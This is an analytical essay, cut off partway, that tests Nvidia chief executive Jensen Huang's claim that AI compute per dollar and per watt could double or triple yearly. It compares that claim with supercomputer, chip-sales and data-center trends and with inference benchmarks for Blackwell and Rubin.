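# Can AI compute grow two to three times a year at constant cost and energy, and what would that mean for AI progress?

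## What the claim says and what would make it true

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine can do, measured in arithmetic operations per second, or the amount a task uses, measured in arithmetic operations. It is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI), along with data and algorithms, and it requires a lot of money and electricity. In November 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI hardware, said that the company hoped to double or triple computing performance every year for ten years and to cut the cost and energy per unit of compute by the same factor. If that happens, a budget and power supply that support one unit of compute at the start will support between about 1,000 and 59,000 units after ten years.

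### Huang's statement

The claim comes from a podcast episode of 7 November 2024, No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on AI Chip Design, Scaling Data Centers* (2024). The hosts asked which big bets Nvidia still had to make over the next ten years. According to the machine-made transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024), Huang answered that "our hope" was to "double or triple performance every year at scale, not at chip", and therefore to "drive the cost down by a factor of 2 or 3" and reduce energy by as much every year. He added that he would not be surprised to end up on "some kind of a hyper Moore's Law curve". The exchange takes up about a minute of the 36-minute episode, according to No Priors' chapter list. Huang gave no baseline, definition of performance or data.

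This machine transcript misspells many names, but its central sentence looks reliable. Nenni, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Predicts ‘Hyper Moore’s Law’ Pace for AI*, reposted a news article that quotes the sentence in the same words as far as "at scale". The article only paraphrases the rest, reporting that the gains would come from the whole system, including software and networking as well as chips, and would make computing much cheaper.

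"At scale, not at chip" refers to a whole data center working on a task. The claim could still be true if a single chip improved by much less than a factor of two each year, as long as faster links between chips and better software made up the difference.

Wallstreetcn's own summary, printed above the transcript, leaves out most of this. It says performance "will" double or triple each year, which presents a hope as a forecast. It also says "energy demand" will fall by two to three times annually, which is a worse mistake because it confuses the energy used per calculation with the total. If each calculation needed half the energy it did a year ago, but data centers did two and a half times as many, their electricity use would rise by a quarter. Huang spoke of driving energy down as a result of better performance, which makes sense only as energy per unit of work. If total energy use fell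 even at the slower of the two rates, halving each year, AI data centers would draw about a thousandth of their present power in ten years.

### The terms

An AI chip is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, which consists of very large batches of multiplications and additions. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. GPUs are the primary hardware for training AI, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Google's TPU is another kind of AI chip.

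Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. In a conversation transcribed by the Milken Institute (2025), Huang described an AI data center as a factory that takes in energy and produces tokens, which are "basically numbers" that software can turn into words, images or robot movements. "Performance" can mean operations per second or tokens per second, which can grow at different rates.

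Operations also differ in how many bits they use for each number. This is the number format, commonly 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory. The circuits that multiply them also need fewer transistors, so designers can fit more of those circuits on a chip, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about computer chips. A chip maker can therefore raise the count of operations per second partly by counting operations on shorter numbers. Huang openly includes this among the sources of the gain, and on the podcast he listed the formats from 64 bits down to 4.

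Moore's law is the forecast by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. It concerns transistors and the economics of making them, not speed, though many people, including Huang, use it as shorthand for the growth of computing performance. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase in a decade, but Huang usually says Moore's law gives a 100-fold increase, which would require doubling every 18 months.

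### One gain, and how it compounds

Suppose $1 million of hardware does a certain amount of work, and next year's hardware does twice as much for the same price. A buyer can then get twice the work for $1 million or the same work for $500,000. Both describe the same doubling of performance per dollar, so multiplying them into a fourfold gain would count it twice. Huang made the same point about Moore's law in a March 2026 keynote, where he described doubling performance at about the same price as "another way of saying" that the cost of computing falls (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026).

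Performance per watt can change separately from performance per dollar. A chip that does twice the work for the same electricity and twice the price halves the energy per calculation but leaves the hardware cost per calculation unchanged. Huang hopes both ratios will improve together. If each calculation then takes half the money and half the energy, a site gets twice the compute, not four times, from the same budget and power supply.

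The weak point in Huang's statement is the "therefore". Better performance lowers the cost and energy of each calculation by the same factor only if the new machine has the same price and draws the same power as the old one, and it may well not. Nvidia's first computer for deep learning, in 2016, had eight GPUs and did 170 trillion operations per second. The March 2026 keynote gives 3.6 billion billion operations per second for a rack of the newest system, Vera Rubin, which is about 21,000 times as many. But that rack links 72 GPUs, and in the same month Huang said, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, that "our computer price is going up". Some of the 21,000-fold increase therefore comes from the machine being bigger and more expensive.

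The quantity to test is therefore constant-cost growth, the yearly factor by which compute would grow if spending and energy use stayed the same. Small differences in this factor compound into very large differences in compute over ten years.

| Constant-cost growth per year | Time to double | Compute after ten years for the same money and energy | Cost by then of a job that costs $1 million now |
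|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 times | 28 months | 19 times | $54,000 |
| 1.41 times (a doubling every two years) | 24 months | 32 times | $31,000 |
| 1.49 times | 21 months | 54 times | $19,000 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 1,024 times | $980 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 59,049 times | $17 |

After a decade, tripling every year gives 58 times as much compute as doubling every year. That gap is slightly larger than the one between doubling every year and the slowest rate in the table. The figure of 1.49 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which found that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. At that pace, it would take a little over 17 years to match ten years of doubling.

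Total compute growth, by contrast, is the yearly factor by which all compute in use or on sale grows, whatever it costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. This is within Huang's range but doesn't confirm his claim, because buyers have also been spending more. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year and sales of compute grow 2.5 times, then spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. The arithmetic is rough, since the sales trend in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) starts in 2024 and the price trend starts in 2023, but the size of the gap is clear enough.

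Huang's other figures do not separate the two quantities. The idea goes back to a 2018 keynote, where Huang announced "a new law" based on a 25-fold speed-up in five years, or 1.9 times a year (recounted in The Chip Letter). Journalists named it Huang's law. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, later stated it as a doubling of AI performance every year, in a speech covered by SHINE's *Nvidia predicts doubling of AI performance*. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports a thousandfold gain for a single GPU over a decade, which is the same rate. So the lower end of the 2024 hope, doubling every year, continues a trend that Nvidia already claimed for its chips, although that claim was about performance, not performance at a fixed price. The upper end, tripling every year, is faster than that trend.

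Other statements go much higher. The Decoder quotes Huang on "Moore's law squared" and a gain of nearly 100,000 times in a decade (though 100 squared is 10,000). PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT* reports a hope of a million times in ten years, counting new algorithms and models as well as chips. A speech transcribed by UniScribe also reaches a million, from an "industry's current trajectory" of fourfold growth a year, which sounds like total compute. Huang told Fridman that the cost of a token was falling by a factor of ten every year, which over a decade would make tokens ten billion times cheaper. These figures measure different things, so they need not contradict each other, but none should be used as evidence for another. The podcast statement is among the more modest, and it can be tested because it specifies both cost and energy.

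Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sells the hardware and customers have a reason to keep buying if they expect each new machine to provide cheaper compute than the last. But he also knows what Nvidia plans to sell. He told Fridman that hardware architectures change about every three years and that Nvidia has to anticipate what AI developers will need two or three years ahead. The roadmap in the March 2026 keynote runs through Rubin and Rubin Ultra to a generation called Feynman. So for the first few years of the decade, Huang was probably talking about designs that Nvidia's engineers already had. He can offer an informed guess about the later years.

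### Four premises

People usually infer from the claim that AI will become far more capable without needing more money or electricity. Neither Huang nor anyone else has laid this out as an argument, but it seems to need the following premises.

1. Performance at constant cost and energy grows two to three times a year.
2. This growth can last a decade.
3. Buyers receive the gain as lower cost and lower energy use.
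4. More compute makes AI more capable at a matching pace.

Premise 1 is false if whole systems doing real work improve by less than a factor of two a year, per dollar or per watt, over several generations of chips. A shorter test would be unreliable because its result would depend heavily on the start date. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. The average of 1.49 is evidence against the premise but doesn't refute it, because it describes chips and Huang was talking about whole systems. Two of the ten years have now passed, so if the premise is true, a system bought at the end of 2026 should do four to nine times as much per dollar and per watt as one from the end of 2024.

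Nobody can test premise 2 directly before 2034, so until then it has to be judged by where the gains come from. If most of them came from steps that engineers can take only once, such as the move to shorter number formats, the past rate is weak evidence about the future one. The premise would also fail if the physical minimum energy per operation were more than a thousandth of what present systems use. Dally expected yearly doubling to continue "for the foreseeable future". The Chip Letter predicts that AI hardware will keep improving faster than Moore's law, but at a declining rate, and quotes Steve Roddy of the chip designer Arm, who thought in 2020 that Huang's law could run out within a decade.

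Premise 3 concerns markets rather than engineering. Whoever runs the machine gets the energy savings, because nobody can charge for electricity it does not use. Users may not get the cost savings, because Nvidia or the cloud companies can raise prices in step with performance, or a shortage can raise prices for everyone. The premise is false if the price users pay for compute falls much more slowly than the hardware improves.

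There is already some reason to doubt the claim. If performance per dollar doubled every year, new hardware would do 32 times as much per dollar as hardware from five years before, and the old chips should sell for about 3% of their original price. But Huang told a Milken Institute (2026) audience in May 2026 that GPUs Nvidia sold four or five years ago were "rising in price faster than good wine". This shows strong demand, as Huang intended, but it also suggests that many buyers cannot get enough new chips at prices that would make the old ones obsolete. Prices may have risen from a low level, and shortages end, so this does not yet refute the claim.

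Premise 4 needs the most interpretation, because doubling compute does not make an AI system twice as capable in any agreed sense. A reasonable reading is that each multiplication of compute makes AI systems more capable, and that these gains do not dwindle to nothing. Huang takes a strong view, telling Fridman that intelligence will "scale by one thing, and that's compute". Premise 4 would be refuted if developers kept multiplying their compute for several years while the best models hardly improved, or if evidence showed that the improvement came from better algorithms and data and would have happened without the extra compute.

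Recent experience appears to fit the premise. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. That is faster than the top of Huang's range, so if spending and electricity use stopped growing, training compute would probably grow more slowly than it does now, even if everything Huang hoped for came true.

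## How fast computing per dollar and per watt has grown

Developers have multiplied the compute behind frontier models fivefold a year partly by using better hardware, and partly by buying more of it, running it for longer and using more electricity. Premise 1 concerns only the better hardware. Two identities separate it from the rest:

total compute = spending × performance per dollar

total compute = power × performance per watt

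Both are true by definition, and growth factors multiply too, so dividing the growth of compute by the growth of spending or power gives the part of that growth that comes from better hardware. Huang's claim is about the second factor on each line. Because he holds money and energy fixed, the slower-growing of these two factors limits how fast compute can grow. Suppose a site has just enough money and power for its current compute, and next year's chips do 1.5 times as much per dollar and 1.3 times as much per watt. The same budget would buy 1.5 times the compute, but the site could power only 1.3 times as much as before.

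Most of the long records track peak performance, the most operations per second a chip can do according to its data sheet. Real jobs use only part of that speed, so peak figures can't settle a claim about whole data centers at work. But peak figures don't depend on the choice of task, so a seller has less room to pick a flattering one.

### The leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest breakdown, with data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to use AI chips, be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The paper's growth rates come from fitting an exponential trend to each quantity, using the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran.

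| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, in 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25 to 1.43 |

Performance grew 2.5 times a year and hardware cost grew 1.9 times, so each dollar of hardware bought about a third more compute every year (2.5 ÷ 1.9 = 1.32). Power grew 2.0 times a year, which implies that performance per watt grew 1.25 times a year, less than the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues fitted directly. The two figures would agree exactly if every regression had used the same systems, because the trend of a ratio is then the ratio of the trends. But the regressions cover slightly different sets because some systems,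 including China's Sunway OceanLight, lack a power or cost figure. Rounding also contributes to the gap, since the paper gives power a doubling time of 13 months, or growth of 1.9 times a year, and 2.5 ÷ 1.9 is close to 1.34.

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth of 2.5 times a year that people often quote as the pace of AI hardware. Over six years, that rate multiplies compute by 244, with a factor of 47 coming from spending and a factor of about 5 from performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add, spending explains 70% of the growth.

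The 1.6-fold yearly gain per chip isn't growth at constant cost either, because the chips became more expensive and drew more power. Together, the growth rates per chip and per watt imply that power per chip rose by about 20% a year. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, at 400 watts and its successor, the H100, at 700. For the next generation, Blackwell, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1,000 to 1,200 watts.

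A regression over 57 systems smooths out accidents of price and timing that can distort a comparison of two machines. Comparing only the fastest systems at the start and end of the period gives much lower gains, of 8% a year per dollar and 16% per watt. The first, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $200 million and drew 13 megawatts. The last, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, so it had 57 times the performance for 35 times the money and 23 times the power. But Oak Ridge appears to have paid little more than half the usual price for its GPUs, and Colossus opened late in the life of the H100.

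The study's main weakness as a test of Huang's claim is that it mostly estimates the cost and power of whole systems from their chips, because few owners publish what they paid or how much power they need. For cost, the researchers multiplied the chips' price by fixed factors for servers, networking and a bulk discount. For power, they multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to cover other equipment, then by a slowly falling factor for cooling and power conversion. An error in a fixed factor doesn't affect the growth rate. But the method can't detect gains from cheaper networks or more efficient servers, which Huang's claim includes, since he said "at scale, not at chip". The sample is also small, covering perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it ends in March 2025, before Blackwell systems could affect the trend.

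### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year takes in the first year of large Blackwell sales. It also has a different basis, since it starts from what all buyers purchased and not only from the largest machines. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The result is an average weighted by spending, so a very good chip that few people buy hardly moves it. Google's TPU v6e, for example, had more than twice the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025, but it received under 3% of that quarter's spending. (Its advantage is partly an accounting matter, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers and Nvidia's at a price that includes Nvidia's margin.)

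The 90% interval for growth in performance per dollar runs from 36% to 66% a year. Over a decade, 36% annual growth would multiply performance per dollar by 22, and 66% would multiply it by 159. Doubling every year would multiply it by 1,024, so even the top of the interval is far below what Huang hoped for.

But the interval comes from only 12 quarters, and nearly all the growth in them came from a single change of chip generation. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by 6% a year. In the second quarter of 2024, buyers spent 70% of their money on the H100 and its close relative the H200, which did about as much per dollar as they had a year before. Another 10% went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. By the last quarter of 2025, 79% of spending went on two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, which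 do 1.8 and 2.3 times as much per dollar as the H100. As buyers switched, the average doubled between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and chips bought in 2025 did 91% more per dollar than those bought in 2024. Once most buyers had switched, the average flattened again, rising by less than 3% from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the same quarterly data.

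The 49% annual growth rate from Epoch AI's series depends on the start and end dates, because the series contains one flat stretch and one step. Simply comparing its first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A longer comparison also gives 49%. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016, for about 5.5 times the price after inflation, which is 37 times the performance per dollar over nine years. The exact match must be partly luck, but a rate that holds across several generations is less likely to result from the choice of dates.

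The same comparison shows the problem with the "therefore" in Huang's statement. Performance per chip grew about 1.8 times a year, not far below Huang's law, but the price per chip also grew about 1.2 times a year.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a slower long-run rate. It estimates that performance per dollar across chip generations has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. That agrees with the 1.32 times a year derived from the supercomputers. Together, these estimates put growth in computing per dollar at 1.3 to 1.5 times a year.

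### How shorter numbers enter the count

Estimates of the growth rate differ partly because they count operations differently. A chip can generally do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Epoch AI therefore multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that shortening the numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. For example, a chip scores 16,000 whether it does 1,000 operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 2,000 on 8-bit numbers.

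Without the adjustment for bit length, the 200-fold gain becomes roughly 800-fold in plain operations, because the P100's shortest fast format was 16 bits and the GB300's is 4. That is 2.1 times a year per chip, which almost exactly matches Huang's law, and 1.7 times a year per dollar. Nvidia and Epoch AI do not disagree about what the chips can do, but their accounts of the last decade differ, largely because of how they treat number formats and prices.

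Which count is fairer depends on the work. If a model gives equally good answers with 4-bit numbers, moving from 16 bits gives its owner four times as much computing, and the adjustment leaves out a real saving. The faster 4-bit circuits are of no use for a calculation that needs 16 bits. Pilz and colleagues avoided the question by counting 16-bit operations, and found that the leading company-owned systems improved by a factor of 2.7 a year. When they instead used the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats, the factor was 3.0, so shorter numbers added about 11% a year between 2019 and 2025.

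The adjustment works less well on the newest chips, because Nvidia has sped up the short formats by more than the rule predicts. Nvidia's data sheet for Vera Rubin lists 4 thousand trillion operations per second per GPU with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 thousand trillion with 8-bit numbers and 35 thousand trillion with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying each figure by the number of bits gives 64, 140 and 140, so the chip's adjusted speed is more than twice as high with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

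*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that vendors' headline figures usually also assume sparsity, meaning that some of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern. The chip can skip these zeros, and its data sheet may count the skipped operations as done. The paper puts Blackwell's dense rate, the ordinary count without sparsity, at about half the commonly quoted number.

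The 21,000-fold gain from Nvidia's first deep learning computer, in 2016, to a Vera Rubin rack compares 16-bit operations on the computer with sparse 4-bit operations on the rack. With dense 16-bit operations for both, the gain is about 1,700-fold. The rack also has nine times as many GPUs, so the gain per GPU is about 190-fold, or 1.7 times a year, without adjusting for higher prices and power use.

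Sparsity can also distort comparisons between successive GPU generations. Tom's Hardware reported that each Rubin GPU has five times the inference performance of a Blackwell GB200 and 3.5 times the training performance, both in 4-bit operations. The training ratio compares the two chips' dense rates. The inference ratio appears to compare Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense rate, since Nvidia's data sheet marks Rubin's inference number as sparse. Using sparse rates for both chips, the ratio would be between 2.5 and 2.8.

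### Performance per watt, with Blackwell and Rubin

In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* estimated that chips' energy efficiency doubled every two years, based on data that did not yet include Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two years later, Epoch AI still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year for leading chips, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. In its example, the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 from 2020. That is a gain of 32% a year, between the two rates.

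Records for whole data centers provide a check that includes Blackwell sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in computing per watt of roughly 1.43 times a year. This estimate is rough because the two records can belong to different sites and because rounding either doubling time by half a month changes the result noticeably, but it provides no evidence that Blackwell brought a yearly doubling per watt.

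Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that computing per watt grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year. This is consistent with the earlier estimates but doesn't independently confirm them, because the fourfold figure already includes an allowance for more efficient hardware.

Rubin is too new to appear in these trends. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia had only recently begun shipping it and had booked no Rubin sales up to July, according to Epoch AI. Rubin's efficiency can still be estimated from Nvidia's data sheet, which gives the dense performance of a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, is a reasonable comparison from the H100 generation.

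| Performance per watt of site power | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, with H100 and H200 chips | 0.66 trillion operations per second | about 1.3 trillion |
| Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin site | 1.6 trillion | 7 trillion |
| Gain | 2.4 times | 5.3 times |
| Gain per year over the four years between H100 and Rubin | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |

The 8-bit figure for Colossus assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed. The comparison probably favors Rubin, because it uses an outside estimate of peak power for Colossus but the manufacturer's own layout for Rubin. Even so, the yearly rates are ordinary, and the 16-bit rate is slower than the trend up to 2025.

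The growth rate depends heavily on the start date. Counting from March 2025, when Colossus reached that size, squeezes the same gains into well under two years and gives growth of about 1.7 times a year in 16-bit operations and 2.7 times in 8-bit ones. The second figure is within Huang's range. But Colossus was filled with a type of chip that Nvidia had been selling since 2022, so counting from 2025 leaves out the time those chips had already been on the market and overstates how fast chips improved.

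### How much of the growth was bought

The table below compares these results with the totals usually cited in discussions of AI compute. The chip sales row is based on sums of Epoch AI's quarterly spending and performance figures, and compares the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025. The training row uses growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, where the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year.

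| What grew | Total compute growth per year | Growth in money or power per year | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fastest supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times (hardware cost) | 1.32 per dollar |
| The same | 2.5 times | 2.0 times (power) | 1.25 per watt |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 3.8 times | 2.7 times (spending) | 1.40 per dollar |
| Largest data center, since 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times (power) | 1.43 per watt |
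| Frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 3.5 times (training cost) | 1.43 per dollar |

Total compute grows 2.5 to 5 times a year, depending on what one counts, while compute per dollar or per watt grows 1.25 to 1.43 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth in spending or power accounts for 70% to 78% of the total in every row. The rows are not fully independent, since they draw on many of the same chips and often on the same price estimates. Still, if the underlying rate were two or three times a year, it would be odd for all five estimates to fall so far below it.

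A change in total compute growth is therefore usually due to a change in spending. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Performance per dollar was almost flat during the sixfold growth, and its best year came after the slowdown. Treating the sixfold figure as the rate of hardware progress would put that rate far above Huang's range during a period when progress had nearly stopped.

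Training compute has also grown because the largest training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. Multiplied by the growth of 3.0 times a year in the leading companies' systems, this gives 4.2 times a year, which matches an earlier estimate of the growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024. Longer runs don't add to growth at constant cost, since a run that takes twice as long occupies the hardware and uses electricity for twice as long. Runs also can't keep lengthening at this rate, because by 2030 the largest would last 16 months and developers would be training on outdated chips.

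### The best evidence for a faster rate

In fairness to Huang, he was talking about the future, and the first year went well for his claim. From the last quarter of 2024, when he spoke, to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data rose by a factor of 1.8. For 2025 as a whole, buyers spent about 1.6 times as much on the chips in the data as in 2024 and got 3.1 times the compute, so better chips contributed more to that year's growth than extra spending did.

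Number formats account for a little of the 91% rise in performance per dollar. Epoch AI found that newly installed compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.7 times in 2025. With the same growth in spending, that implies a rise of about 66% in performance per dollar, which is still well above the long-run average.

One year like this is not enough, because Nvidia doesn't introduce a new generation every year. The GB200 went on sale in the last quarter of 2024, and Rubin followed about two years later. The GB300, released between them, was an upgrade that did about a third more computing per dollar. Doubling with each generation, every two years, means growing 1.41 times a year, which is roughly the long-run rate.

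Rubin is a larger step than that. A Rubin GPU does 3.5 times as many dense 4-bit operations per second as a GB200, and its power needs may be similar. Nvidia's layout allows 2.5 kilowatts of site power for each Rubin GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that a site draws twice the rated power of its chips, so a GB200 rated at 1,200 watts would need about 2.4 kilowatts. On these figures, 4-bit performance per watt would grow about 3.4 times in two years, or 1.8 times a year, the most for any recent generation. In 16-bit operations, the gain per GPU is only about 1.6 times.

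This allows an early check on Huang's claim, which by now requires a gain of four to nine times per dollar and per watt. Rubin falls somewhat short of a fourfold gain per watt, even with a favorable number format and Nvidia's own layout. Its gain per dollar could reach 3.5 times if Nvidia charged the same for a Rubin GPU as for a GB200, but Huang has said that prices are going up. A buyer moving straight from the H100, which was still the most common purchase in late 2024, would see a bigger improvement, but part of it was already available with Blackwell. If low-precision calculations count in full and prices don't rise, the lower end of Huang's range was nearly right for peak performance in these two years, while the upper end was far too high.

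The other reply is that peak performance leaves out much of what Huang had in mind, such as faster links between chips and better software. Epoch AI prices only the chip or its module, without the server and network, and warns that performance per dollar on a real workload can differ substantially from a figure based on peak performance. These omissions could hide gains, or losses if networks take a growing share of the cost, but recent evidence points to gains. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of peak compute could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

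Multiplying that by the 1.49 for performance per dollar gives about 2.6 times a year, well inside Huang's range. However, the two factors cover different periods, and one year of one kind of work is a narrow basis for a ten-year claim. The most promising way for premise 1 to hold is still for hardware performance per dollar to improve by a third to a half each year while systems also get much better at using the hardware.

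## Why gains in useful output look larger than gains in raw operations

Huang likes to judge a data center by the tokens it produces, and Nvidia's systems seem to improve much faster on that measure than in peak operations. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300, a Blackwell system that had been in full production for about a year. If gains like that were typical, output would grow far faster than the doubling or tripling every year that Huang hopes for.

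Useful output is what a whole system delivers on a real task, usually measured in tokens per second, per dollar or per megawatt. It is closer to what buyers want than peak performance is, but the same system's output varies with the model, the length of the requests and especially how fast each user must receive tokens. In the most detailed outside analysis so far, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 at ordinary speeds. Gains of 10 or 30 times come mostly from comparisons in which the older system serves very few users at once or runs old software.

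### Memory bandwidth and links between chips

A language model handles a request in two phases. Prefill processes the prompt, many tokens at a time. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every decode step, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory. With only one user, they do just one multiplication and one addition with each weight before they need the next, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can fetch per second, often limits decode speed.

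Mynavi News' *NVIDIA次世代GPU「Rubin」動作開始。AIエージェントでBlackwell GB200比最大4.8倍のスループット* (2026) gives a Rubin rack's total memory bandwidth as 1,400 terabytes per second, or about 19 terabytes per second for each of its 72 GPUs. Each GPU can do 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, so to reach its peak it must do about 1,800 operations with every byte it fetches. But each byte holds only two 4-bit weights, and computing one user's next token takes only four operations with them. A GPU serving a single user would run at about 0.2% of its peak, and doubling its arithmetic circuits would not speed up the answer. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes this kind of comparison, called roofline analysis, as a way to find out whether memory or arithmetic limits a task.

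The remedy is batching. If the GPU serves 100 users together, it can fetch each weight once and use it for 100 tokens. On the figures above, arithmetic would become the limit at around 450 users. In practice, another limit often comes first. The system also stores intermediate results for every token of each user's conversation, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. This store, called the KV cache, is different for each user, so batching doesn't reduce the work of reading it. It can also be very large, because conversations can be long. In SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, which come from real sessions with a coding agent, the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

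Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, an open model, take up about 1,500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes six GPUs.

Most large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over many GPUs leaves more memory on each for users' caches, but tokens must then travel between GPUs at every layer. Inside a rack they use NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. The links that leave the rack are 18 times slower, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. A rack of 72 linked GPUs can therefore outperform eight-GPU servers on these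 models by far more than the difference in their chips' arithmetic speed.

### Speed for each user against total output

Interactivity is the speed at which one user receives tokens. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a GPU serving many requests at once produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Operators have to balance total output against speed for each user.

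SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, measures the trade-off with InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that it reruns as software improves. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* gives these results for GB300 running Kimi K2.5-family models with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second from each GPU | Cost per million tokens |
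|---|---|---|
| 63 | 10,203 | $0.06 |
| 103 | 1,685 | $0.38 |
| 143 | 731 | $0.88 |

Serving each user 2.3 times as fast cuts total output by a factor of 14. Every row uses the same hardware, yet this factor is larger than most of the gains Nvidia reports from one generation to the next.

A simplified model helps to explain why comparisons between generations are so sensitive to speed. Suppose memory bandwidth is the only limit. Let M be the bandwidth, W the size of the weights, K the size of each user's cache and s the number of tokens per second each user must receive. Each step has to fetch the weights once and every user's cache once, and it has to finish in 1/s seconds. This fixes the number of users and the total output:

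users = (M ÷ s − W) ÷ K

total tokens per second = s × users = (M − s × W) ÷ K

Total output falls as s rises, reaching zero at s = M ÷ W, where fetching the weights uses all the bandwidth. If a new machine has twice the bandwidth at the same price and power, it produces (2 − x) ÷ (1 − x) times as many tokens as the old one, where x is the required speed as a fraction of the old machine's limit. That is about 2 times as many at very low speeds, 3 times at half the old limit, 11 times at 90% of it and 34 times at 97%. Beyond the old limit, the ratio has no meaning because the old machine can't provide the service.

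Real systems are more complicated than this simple model, partly because operators can speed up an AI model by spreading it over more GPUs. But the simple model accounts for the main pattern in the published results, that an ordinary hardware improvement can multiply useful output by almost any factor if the comparison is made close enough to the old system's limit.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

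In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips in the cloud, published the first measurements of Vera Rubin. It ran DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, and reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on GB200 at the same interactivity. Ibarra and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, then put CoreWeave's data and their own InferenceX results on the same basis and compared them. The SemiAnalysis team had not verified the Rubin data, which came from a pre-production rack.

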